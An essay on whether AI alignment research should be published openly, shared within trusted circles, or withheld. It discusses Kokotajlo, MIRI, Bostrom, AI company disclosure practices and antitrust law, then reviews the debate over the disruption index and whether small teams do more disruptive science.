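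He proposed a compromise. Companies would tell the public how capable their best internal systems were and publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believed those systems were not endangering people. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the companies' internal models to look for misalignment and do alignment research. Companies would keep the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, private so that terrorists could not get them.

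Kokotajlo estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and the safety cases. He did not explain how he got this range, and he said he was less confident in his specific proposals than in his general argument.

One commenter objected that the Soviet comparison is weak evidence about competition within the United States, since American companies probably do not spy on one another as effectively. Rivals could use test scores and model access to see which lines of research were working and to raise money, and could train their own models on the leading model's answers. Another replied that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while the public, lacking a credible source, can dismiss the rumours as hype.

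Both could be right, because the parts of the compromise carry different risks. A test score shows that something is possible but reveals little about how to do it, while letting ten thousand people use the model gives rivals more chances to copy its abilities. Monitoring would reduce that risk, though nobody in the exchange could say by how much. The value of the compromise also depends on whether companies would spend less on safety if their rivals were closer behind, and the commenters offered no evidence on that.

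Another critic doubted that transparency would spread power, because whoever chooses the system's goals holds the power even if the public is watching. Kokotajlo accepted that the same few people would still make the decisions. He claimed only that they would hear from a wider range of people, and that a small group would find it harder to seize power if the rest of society knew what was happening. For that purpose, companies must tell the public what their systems can do, since voters and legislators cannot respond to what they don't know about. Looking for misalignment takes many skilled people with access to the models, but not the whole public.

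His argument does not directly answer MIRI's. Kokotajlo wanted companies to reveal what their systems could do and why they believed them safe, while MIRI wanted to withhold ideas that might help someone build such systems. A researcher could support all of his proposals and still keep some theory unpublished. That secrecy would be harder to defend once a company relied on the theory to show that its AI was safe, because outsiders could not properly check the safety case without reading the theory.

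## The case for sharing within a limited circle

Some researchers want to share results with people they trust outside their own group, but not with the public. In 2023, five years after he announced MIRI's policy, Nate Soares proposed this for interpretability. He thought researchers whose understanding of AI systems could significantly advance capabilities should stop publishing it. They could instead share it freely within a network of people from several organisations who had committed not to use it to advance capabilities.

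He did not think it was time to close the field. He guessed that interpretability was not near any insight that would greatly improve capabilities, and that closure would hinder the growth it still needed. But he expected that if the work went well enough to matter, it would start producing serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. He also thought that many people could make progress on interpretability in small steps. A larger circle is therefore more valuable for interpretability than for the serial conceptual work he had used to defend MIRI's secrecy.

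A commenter suggested that such a network could use lists of trusted people and organisations, nondisclosure agreements, standard security levels for messages, and perhaps a forum off the public internet.

Another proposal is to put the whole circle inside one organisation, where researchers can talk freely with each other but not with outsiders, much as they did at Los Alamos. The critic of MIRI who suggested this wanted several small teams at MIRI to pursue different approaches. The critic doubted that MIRI had lived up to this role, worried that big organisations go bad, and offered a closed annual conference as an alternative. A single employer can enforce its rules more easily than a network can, but its teams share managers and funders, so they are more likely to share blind spots too.

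### Which results to share

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness as several separate choices in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). An AI project can choose how much to reveal of its source code, its scientific ideas, its safety methods, its systems' abilities and its goals. He judged each kind of openness by its effect on two problems: getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, and getting the people who control those systems to serve the common good.

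Openness about science and code worried him most. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. Suppose making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead must either skip it or let a less careful rival go first. A safety measure that makes the system much slower creates the same problem.

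He called openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much of the rest. Developers get more objective feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outside criticism should therefore help safety research more than capabilities research. Outsiders may also care more about safety than a company's own staff, although the reverse could be true for an exceptionally safety-minded group.

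MIRI's whole case concerns the exception he allowed, and Bostrom offered no test for telling which safety ideas fall under it.

He generally welcomed openness about goals because it helps projects whose aims appeal to many people. It also gives rivals less reason to cut corners if they expect to benefit from a competitor's success. He found openness about capabilities harder to judge, since it helps society prepare but could intensify the race.

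The best policy may also change over time. Ideas published long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by then anyway, so a project could start open and close later, as Soares wanted interpretability research to do. But Bostrom pointed out that a project that can close whenever it likes cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

Bostrom's analysis also identifies a risk for small closed groups. In the extreme case where nobody shares anything, each group must make every discovery itself, and a larger group's advantage grows faster than its size. Suppose a solution has four parts, and doubling a group's size raises its chance of finding each part from 20% to 40%. Its chance of finding all four then rises sixteenfold, from 0.16% to 2.56%. If groups share what they find and the winner adds only the last part, doubling a group's size only roughly doubles its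 chance of winning. Small groups therefore have the most to gain from sharing within a circle. A closed group that can still read other people's papers is better off than one in the extreme case.

### Rules for a circle

Soares's network would admit people based on a promise. The best-known existing circle, the Frontier Model Forum, admits companies that build powerful AI. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). These companies can test a safety method on the most capable models, but they also have the most to gain from any capability insight it yields. A circle of academics and nonprofits would be less tempted to exploit such insights but would have less access to those models.

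Members must also agree on how long to withhold a result. A fixed delay suits a result that becomes less dangerous with time, such as a way around a model's safeguards that the developer can soon block. It does little for an insight that would speed up capabilities research whenever it was released. For such an insight, the circle needs a condition for release and a date to review that condition, so that secrecy does not continue out of habit.

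A circle's error rate depends on who decides what to publish. Suppose ten members each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous result for a safe one, and their mistakes are independent. If any member may publish alone, the circle will publish a dangerous result about 65% of the time. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If every member instead has a veto, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking a safe result for a dangerous one, the circle will block about 65% of its safe results. A majority vote makes both errors much rarer, provided that members do not simply copy one another's judgments.

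A member can defect by leaking a result, by taking results without contributing any, or by using a result to build a stronger model. The last is hard to detect, because it is rarely possible to tell from a finished product which ideas went into it. Expelled members lose access to future results but keep what they have already learned. A circle can limit the damage by sharing minor results first and more sensitive ones as trust grows, but this slows the exchange that the circle was formed to provide.

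### What AI companies publish and withhold

Large AI companies already share different information with different audiences. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes much of its safety research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies can adopt published safety methods and that detailed risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. His view on safety methods is close to Bostrom's.

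Anthropic does hold some things back. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted version of the company's August 2026 risk report. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei's remedy was to give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. They had begun work by November. The evaluator METR, which reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, had already seen material that the public had not.

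OpenAI publishes system cards describing the safety tests on its major models, but it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. That year OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that they used only models that were already public. In September 2026 OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

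Google DeepMind has faced the most criticism for delay. At an international summit in 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (its version of a system card), then published a six-page one three weeks later (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

The Financial Times relied on seven current and former scientists for its report on DeepMind's six-month embargo, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) shows that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish anything. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked some papers entirely. According to Sherwood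 News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

All four accounts repeat the same newspaper report, so they do not confirm one another. If the report is right, DeepMind chose what to withhold largely for commercial reasons. A paper on a model's weaknesses may be what outside safety researchers need, and withholding it does little to prevent capability spillover.

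Safe Superintelligence is at the far end of the range. It showed its research to Nvidia but not to the public, and as far as outsiders can tell, it shares its work only with investors.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which makes a circle of AI companies legally risky. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for companies to coordinate on slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreement to slow down gives subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation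 or an exemption.

The suit is about slowing development, and companies could share alignment results without promising to slow anything. But Soares's network depends on a promise not to advance capabilities. That promise would probably raise little legal concern among academics, but between competing companies it would look much like the agreement the plaintiffs allege.

Fear of antitrust law can also discourage technical conversations that may be legal. An article in Just Security argues that company lawyers are cautious, and in late 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Chinese developers have been training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that its members had been careful even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed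 how to counter it. The article acknowledges that commercial competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. It comes from people who had developed a legislative proposal on the subject, so they are not neutral about the need for a new law.

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to begin. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

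By July 2026 two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, had introduced a bill to protect such cooperation. It lists six kinds of risk, including a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI. A company that was sued would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The controls address the risk that a company will use a shared safety result to improve its product, though this would still be hard to catch. Alignment theory with no clear link to a listed risk might get no protection.

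The companies' request for an exemption faces political opposition. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

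In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle the coordination under current law.

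The experts were considering a harder case than the exchange of research, so some of them might worry less about a circle that shared only alignment results. But guidance would not stop private plaintiffs, such as those who brought the September suit, because it only describes how federal agencies intend to enforce the law.

### The person outside the circle

Polanyi doubted that anyone can pick the right contributors in advance, and his doubt applies to any circle, even a well-run one. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other. He built on a published method that leading experts had failed to extend far enough. A committee choosing the best people for the problem probably would not have picked him.

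Zhang's case is famous because it is unusual, but even a well-chosen circle can lose a lot if a problem has many steps. If a circle includes the best-placed person for any given step 70% of the time, it includes all four people for a four-step problem only about 24% of the time. Its members may still find the other steps, but probably later.

Defenders of a circle can reply that it could still publish its open questions and harmless results, then invite in anyone who does good work on them. Soares's timing also helps, because a field that closes late has already had years to attract people. Even then, some outsiders would never learn that the circle needed them.

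Defenders of limited sharing can also point out that the unknown reader may work on capabilities. Safety researchers are a small minority in AI, so most potential readers of a public result work on capabilities. The case for restriction depends on how many people in each group would use the result. Restricting a result that only alignment researchers would bother to read loses a lot and gives little protection, while the opposite holds for one that would immediately improve a commercial model.

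The reply works only if newcomers can join the circle. The Frontier Model Forum has no startups or smaller companies among its members, so someone like Zhang would first have to get a job at one of the large ones.

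## The finding that small teams disrupt and large teams develop

The main evidence that breakthroughs come from small teams is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, *Nature*, 2019). The paper looks for the works, among tens of millions, that opened a new direction. Citation counts cannot identify them, because people cite some papers for starting a subject and others for settling an existing question. The paper instead uses the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith devised for patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (2017).

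### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith reasoned that when an invention breaks with the past, later inventors cite it and stop citing the work it was built on. When an invention improves on existing technology, later inventors tend to cite it together with its predecessors.

The same reasoning applies to papers. To score one, take every later paper that cites it or anything in its reference list, and count three groups:

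- N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The disruption index is then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

The disruption index runs from −1, when every later paper cites the work together with its references, to +1, when every later paper cites the work but none of its references.

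Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both the paper and its references, and 60 cite only the references. Then D is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.20. If instead 10 cite only the paper and 30 cite both, D is −0.20. The paper has 40 citations in both cases, so a citation count would not distinguish them.

A large N_R pulls the score towards zero. If 960 later papers, instead of 60, had cited only the references, the two scores would be 0.02 and −0.02. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, note that N_R was meant to lower the scores of disruptive papers but also makes developmental papers look less developmental.

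Most papers score very close to zero, because nearly all of them cite something much better known. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, found that a typical paper's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper did. They put the median score at about −0.0001. Because scores are so close to zero, Wu, Wang and Evans reported most of their results as percentiles, which show where a paper ranks. Only about a quarter of the papers they studied scored above zero.

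They illustrated the index with two physics papers that have similar numbers of citations. In the first, from 1987, Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that systems such as sandpiles can drift by themselves into a state where a tiny disturbance may set off an avalanche of any size. Most later authors cite this paper without its references, and it scores 0.86, in the top 1%. In the second, from 1995, Wolfgang Ketterle's group reported turning a gas of sodium atoms into a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter Einstein had predicted in the 1920s. Later authors usually cite this paper along with earlier work, and it scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%.

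Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for that work, so a paper with a low score can still be important. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) found negative scores for 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers and called development "no less important than disruption".

To check the index, Wu, Wang and Evans asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their own fields. The average score was in the top 2% for the papers named as disruptive and in the bottom 13% for those named as developmental. This is encouraging, but the panel was small, and its members had first seen the two physics papers as examples of what to look for.

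### Disruption falls as teams grow

Wu, Wang and Evans collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They could score only about 27 million of them for disruption. Most of the rest had never been cited or copied, or were older patents whose records did not show who had added each citation. In all three kinds of work, average disruption fell as teams grew from one person to fifty.

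| Kind of work | Number scored | What counted as a citation | Fall in disruption from 1 to 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers | 24.2 million | A reference in a later paper | 70 percentiles |
| US patents | 2.5 million | A reference supplied by a later applicant | 30 percentiles |
| Projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 26,900 | A main contributor to another project copying the code | 50 percentiles |

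Teams of fifty are rare, and 98% of the papers had ten authors or fewer, but disruptiveness differed widely even within that range. About 8.6% of single-author papers were among the most disruptive 5%, roughly six times the share of ten-author papers (1.4%). Ten-author papers were more likely than single-author papers to be among the most cited 5%.

Adding a person to a team changes the disruption index, D, very little. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 draft of the study, found that D fell by about 0.0002 for each additional person when the same scientist moved to a larger team. Evans told Times Higher Education, in *Small research teams produce ‘riskier, more disruptive science’*, that adding even one person typically makes a difference. That may be true in percentiles, because so many papers have scores near zero that small differences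 in D become large differences in rank. A score of −0.0009 falls at the 46th percentile and a score of 0.0008 at the 77th. The gap among the most disruptive 5% is better evidence that team size matters, since it does not depend on ranking papers that are nearly tied.

The decline was steeper among highly cited papers. It appeared in every period the researchers examined and in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences. The database covered only journals, so the study provides little evidence about computer science, the field closest to alignment research.

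Wu, Wang and Evans found that disruption fell with team size among both theoretical and empirical papers, using the number of figures in a paper as a rough sign of its type. Separating the two types matters because small teams might choose different kinds of work. Theorists often work alone, while experiments need more people. Disruption also fell with team size among review articles, and when they removed self-citations.

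Another possible explanation is that more original scientists join small teams. To test this, the researchers compared papers by the same person, controlling for year and broad topic. In the 2017 draft, about two-thirds of the effect remained, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But a scientist may write up a strange new idea alone and recruit nine colleagues for a project with a more predictable outcome. The researchers acknowledge that their controls may miss such differences between projects.

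Mirta Galesic, a social scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested to The Conversation that team size may reflect how developed an idea is. A few people start work on an unusual idea, and more people and money follow if it survives. In that case, splitting a large team into small ones would not make its work more disruptive.

The patent result also depends on whose citations are counted. Patent applicants cite earlier inventions, and so do the officials who examine their applications. Wu, Wang and Evans used only the applicants' citations, because they thought examiners tend to cite competing technologies rather than those an invention was built on. That is a reasonable choice, but in the draft's data for 2009, disruption fell with team size using applicants' citations and rose using examiners' citations.

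The researchers also examined 877 papers that had won their authors Nobel Prizes. These papers had an average score of 0.10, which would put a paper in the top 2%. Disruptive papers by three or fewer authors were nearly three times as common among them as among other papers from the same journals and period. This suggests that the index measures something experts value, but it does not show that small teams win most prizes. Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the small-team advantage is largely an artefact of how the index is calculated.

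### Older ideas and slower recognition

Wu, Wang and Evans attribute the pattern to how teams use earlier research. For each work, they measured the average age of its references and how often others had cited them. Small teams drew on older, less popular work, while larger teams built on recent successes. About 7.2% of solo papers were among the 5% with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of ten-author papers.

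As teams grew to about ten members, they combined ideas from a wider range of journals. Beyond that size, unusual combinations became rarer, and eventually rarer than among solo authors. The researchers concluded that large teams search more broadly and small teams more deeply.

Small teams also waited longer for recognition. On average, papers by one or two authors ranked twice as high as papers by ten on the Sleeping Beauty index, which is high when a paper attracts little notice for years and then many citations at once. A small team that revives a forgotten result may have to wait for an audience, which a large team improving on a popular result already has in the people working on the same problem.

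Waiting for disruptive work to be recognized is risky. Over the first 20 years, developmental papers were more likely than disruptive ones to be among the most cited 1%. After more than 30 years, disruptive papers were more likely to be in that group. But over almost any period, disruptive papers were also more likely to be among the least cited 10%.

Large teams often took up small teams' work when it did succeed. The researchers identified 2,640 small-team papers that had attracted exceptional attention after a long delay. Large teams eventually cited these in more than 650,000 papers and made up a growing share of those citing them. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because large teams became more common throughout science over the same period.

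Citations show which earlier works a team used, but not why it chose them. Evans thinks large groups have to find common ground, and that most members will agree on "yesterday's hits". He also told Physics World that small teams have less to lose from an odd idea, since they cannot compete with large teams at extending established work. A large team needs steady funding and visible success to keep paying its members, so failure harms it more.

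John Walsh, who studies innovation, suggested in The Conversation that small teams may instead begin with ordinary ideas but find it easier to change course when something unexpected turns up. The data can't show whether this explains the finding or small teams start with different ideas. If small teams do better because they can change course, a large organisation might get some of the benefit by letting a few members leave the main project to pursue an unexpected result.

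The link between obscure references and disruption may also be partly arithmetic. A paper that cites only little-known works tends to have a small N_R. In the worked example, cutting N_R from 960 to 60 raised the score from 0.02 to 0.20, even though later work cited the paper in the same way. This arithmetic cannot fully explain why larger teams score lower, because Wu, Wang and Evans found that scores also fell as teams grew when they left N_R out of the index.

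### What the authors wanted funders to do

Wu, Wang and Evans called both small and large teams essential, since small teams open directions that large teams then develop, and they urged science agencies to support a variety of team sizes. Some projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are too expensive for a small team. Owen-Smith, who helped devise the index, also told The Scientist that science needs a mixture.

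Evans advised funding many small, largely disconnected efforts because he expected most of them to fail or make little difference. He thought funders should accept this for the sake of a few large successes.

The study provides stronger support for the advice to fund small teams than for the advice to keep them disconnected. It compared individual works by team size. It did not compare small teams that shared ideas during their projects with similar teams that worked apart. Disconnected teams may be less likely to converge on the same popular idea, but they may also repeat one another's failures.

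According to the study, funding small teams is also not enough by itself to produce disruptive work. The study included about 478,000 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from large government agencies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan. On average these papers were more developmental than most, and those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write safe proposals to please them, or teams may feel bound to a plan once it is funded. If so, small teams also need the freedom to change their plans.

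### No closed groups in the data

The study covers only public work, so it compares small open teams with large open teams. It includes no closed teams, so it cannot show whether a small team would have done better or worse by keeping its results secret. In their 2017 draft, Wu and colleagues said they could be confident of the pattern only for the projects in their three databases.

The patents suggest, at most, that secrecy during a project is compatible with disruptive work. Many of the inventors worked in private until they applied for a patent, and the link between team size and disruption also held among the five companies with the most patents. But the researchers did not record how secretive each team had been, and all of these teams eventually disclosed what they had made.

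The index could not measure a closed group's success even if someone added the group's results to the data. Under the study's definition, a work is disruptive if later authors have read it and used it in place of earlier work. If no outsider can cite a result, N_F and N_B are both zero. However good the result is, D is then zero, or undefined if nobody cites its references either.

Lin, Li and Wu's *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025) concludes that small teams often need a decade or more before the value of their work shows in citations. This lends some support to Soares's view that outsiders would make little immediate use of MIRI's early results. But if other researchers need ten years to appreciate an idea once they can read it, a group that withholds it for five years may have to wait fifteen years for its effect. Unpublished ideas are also unavailable to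 later small teams that search old, neglected papers for new directions.

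## Whether the small-team finding is an artefact of measurement

Wu, Wang and Evans found that average disruption falls as teams grow. They measured disruption with the index D, so the result is evidence about team size only if D is not also affected by something else that differs between small and large teams. Critics have focused on one candidate, the length of a paper's reference list.

### How a longer reference list changes D

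In the earlier example, a paper has a D of 0.20. Thirty later papers cite it but not its references (N_F), 10 cite both (N_B), and 60 cite only the references (N_R). Suppose the paper has ten references.

Now suppose the same paper had listed ten more sources. If 12 of the 30 papers counted as citing it alone also cite one of the added sources, they move from N_F to N_B. If 200 other papers cite the added sources but not this paper, they join N_R.

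| Change | N_F | N_B | N_R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten references | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 12 papers move from N_F to N_B | 18 | 22 | 60 | −0.04 |
| 200 papers join N_R | 30 | 10 | 260 | 0.07 |
| Both changes | 18 | 22 | 260 | −0.01 |

The paper's contribution is the same in every row. Moving papers from N_F to N_B lowers D and can make it negative. Adding papers to N_R only moves D towards zero.

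This matters for team size because large teams often cite more. Among papers from the 2010s with at least five references, Huang and Xie found that single authors averaged 36 references and teams of ten or more averaged 43. The pattern is less consistent in older papers; in the 1980s, single authors averaged 25 references and the largest teams 22. But averages can mislead, because single authors also write many papers with very short reference lists, and those papers tend to have the highest scores.

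### Citation inflation

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the growth of science drives D down. Scientists publish more papers each year and cite more works in each one. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. The total number of citations doubles about every 14 years.

Even one reference can change D a lot. Petersen and colleagues compared two imaginary papers that differ only in how often other researchers cite one of their references. D is 0.69 when that reference is cited at a rate typical of the 1980s, but 0.45 at a rate typical of the 2000s. For example, D falls by this amount if N_F is 10, N_B is 1 and N_R rises from 2 to 9.

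The average disruption index, D, fell over the same decades that teams grew, so anyone who pools old and new papers will tend to find lower D for larger teams, even if team size has no effect. Wu, Wang and Evans controlled for publication year in their regressions, but not for the number of references or citations.

To isolate the effect, Petersen and colleagues simulated 150 years of growth in citation networks that contained no teams and no discoveries. Average D fell as the reference lists lengthened. When the researchers stopped the lists from growing in year 108, D began to rise. A long decline in D can therefore occur without any change in the originality of research.

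They also found a natural comparison in the journal *PNAS*, which in 2011 began offering a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. About one in eight of the 18,644 research articles they studied from 2011 to 2015 used it. These articles had an average of 57 references, against 41 in the standard format, but similar numbers of authors and citations. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and the difference in reference lists accounted for the whole gap. But the gap was small, at about 0.001, or 15% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread around their average), according to the tables in an earlier version, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024).

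The *PNAS* comparison is good evidence that longer lists pull scores towards zero. It is weaker evidence that they make papers look developmental, because the researchers compared only each score's distance from zero and ignored its sign. Authors also chose the format themselves, so the longer articles may have differed in content. The researchers also compared formats rather than small and large teams.

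Petersen and colleagues analysed the effect of team size in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. They compared each article with others from the same journal and year, controlled for the number of references and citations, and counted citations for five years after publication. With these controls, D rose slightly as teams grew from three authors to 25, which is the opposite direction to the 2019 finding. The difference between a team of two and a team of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they considered too small to matter for policy, so the result gives little reason to prefer large teams.

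Such small effects can change direction with the choice of controls. When Petersen and colleagues looked at team size alone in the earlier version's data on 6.9 million articles, larger teams had scores farther from zero. Once the researchers controlled for references and citations, larger teams' scores were closer to zero.

### Slow recognition

In 2025 Lin and colleagues, including Lingfei Wu, who led the 2019 study, traced the positive slope to the five-year citation window. Using similar regressions with the same controls for references and citations, they also found that D rose with team size for papers from 2015 with a five-year window, but it fell for papers from 2000 with a 20-year window. In a separate analysis of papers from six years, the slope turned negative once the window reached ten years.

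Papers from 2000 and 2015 might differ in other ways, so the researchers also scored a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005 twice, once with a short window and once with a long one. The direction of the result again depended on the length of the window.

Their explanation is that small teams' papers take longer to attract citations, so a count that stops after five years misses much of their influence. The mix of citations may also change over time. Early readers of a new idea probably know the older work and cite both, which would add to N_B first. People who arrive ten years later may cite only the new paper, which would add to N_F.

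This reply weakens the claim that reference lists explain the whole small-team advantage, since the negative slope returned even with reference counts in the regression. It does not fully answer Petersen and colleagues, because Lin and colleagues did not rerun the version that compares papers within the same journal and year. They expected that comparison to make no significant difference.

### Trying 320 models

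The two sides had used different data, citation windows and controls, so nobody could tell which choice produced the disagreement. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran every combination of the disputed choices on one set of papers. The resulting 320 models covered five versions of the index and four citation windows, each with and without reference counts, citation counts, extreme cases and comparisons within the same author's work.

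The versions of the index differ in what counts towards N_B. In the standard version, a later paper counts if it cites the work and at least one of the work's references. In the strictest version, it must cite at least five of those references, so a passing citation to one famous source has less influence on the score.

Of the 320 models, 222 showed a statistically significant negative effect of team size, 38 showed a significant positive one, and 60 gave no clear result. The authors could reproduce both earlier findings from the same data. The result depended most on the version of the index, whether the model controlled for citations, and whether it compared papers by the same person.

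Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the models they thought implausible. They kept only models that controlled for citations, used a window of at least ten years, and compared work by the same author, since creative people may prefer small teams. Of the 60 models left, 58 gave a significant negative effect and none gave a significant positive one.

They kept models both with and without reference counts because someone with a radically new idea may have little earlier work to cite. The physicist Jorge Hirsch listed only six references in the paper that introduced the h-index, a popular measure of a researcher's output, and that paper started a new line of research. If small teams have more ideas of this kind, a short reference list is part of how they disrupt, and a model that holds its length constant removes some of the effect it is supposed to measure. But if lists are short for other reasons,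 such as a journal's page limit, a model that leaves out their length exaggerates the effect. Citation data alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

The effect was also tiny. On average across the 60 models, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a team of two. If scores followed a bell curve, a random paper by the smaller team would outscore one by the larger team about 51% of the time. The largest gap in any model was 8% of a standard deviation, while the gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile was 30%.

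These results come from an unusual sample. Leibel and Bornmann kept only papers whose references were all in the database, which left 187,103 of the 8.6 million published from 2000 to 2005. They then dropped uncited papers, papers with fewer than ten references and authors with only one paper in the sample, which left 108,322. About four-fifths of these were in biology or medicine. Leibel and Bornmann also warn that their method overstates statistical certainty, because a paper with several authors can enter the analysis several times. The 58 out of 60 result is therefore better evidence of the effect's consistent direction than of its exact size.

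### Equal reference lists

Huang and Xie reopened the question in October 2026 with an analysis of about 47 million papers. They found that average D falls steeply as reference lists lengthen. It turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30, and then stays close to zero.

They tested how much of this fall is mechanical by randomly shuffling the links between papers, while keeping each paper's number of references and citations almost unchanged. Shuffling destroys any real pattern of disruption, yet about 85% of the fall remained. But in a shuffled network, hardly any later paper cites both a work and one of its references, so N_B is almost zero. The test therefore shows how N_R dilutes scores, but not how much of the move from N_F to N_B is mechanical.

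Next, they randomly deleted references from papers by two or more authors until the reference lists had the same mix of lengths as those of single-author papers, and then recalculated D. Before the deletions, D fell with team size at every citation window from two to 30 years, but afterwards it rose with team size at every window. Lin and colleagues had found that a longer window brought the small-team advantage back, but here it did not.

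The deletions may have created some of the reversal, so this evidence may be weaker than it looks. Deleting a third of a paper's references at random differs from choosing a shorter list, because it may remove the work that the paper extends. Later papers that cite both the paper and that work would then count towards N_F instead of N_B, and a developmental paper would look disruptive. Only papers by two or more authors had references deleted. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain as well as how many, and they call the exercise a diagnostic, not a test of cause and effect. A cleaner comparison would use papers that had the same number of references to begin with.

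### The One-Reference Disruption Index

Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. It scores a paper against each of its references separately. For one reference, r:

1D(r) = (N_F(r) − N_B(r)) / (N_F(r) + N_B(r) + N_R(r))

- N_F(r) is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not r.
- N_B(r) is the number that cite both.
- N_R(r) is the number that cite r but not the paper.

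A paper's 1D is the average of these scores. An additional reference adds one more score to the average but does not increase the denominators of the other scores. Huang and Xie estimated the average from 30 random draws from each paper's reference list.

Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper that has one famous reference and nine obscure ones. Eighty of the 100 also cite the famous reference, and so do 400 other papers, so that reference scores (20 − 80) / 500, or −0.12. Five of the 100 and 15 other papers cite each obscure reference, so each of these scores (95 − 5) / 115, or 0.78. The average of the ten scores is 0.69. By this measure the paper is highly disruptive, although most papers that cite it also cite its famous reference.

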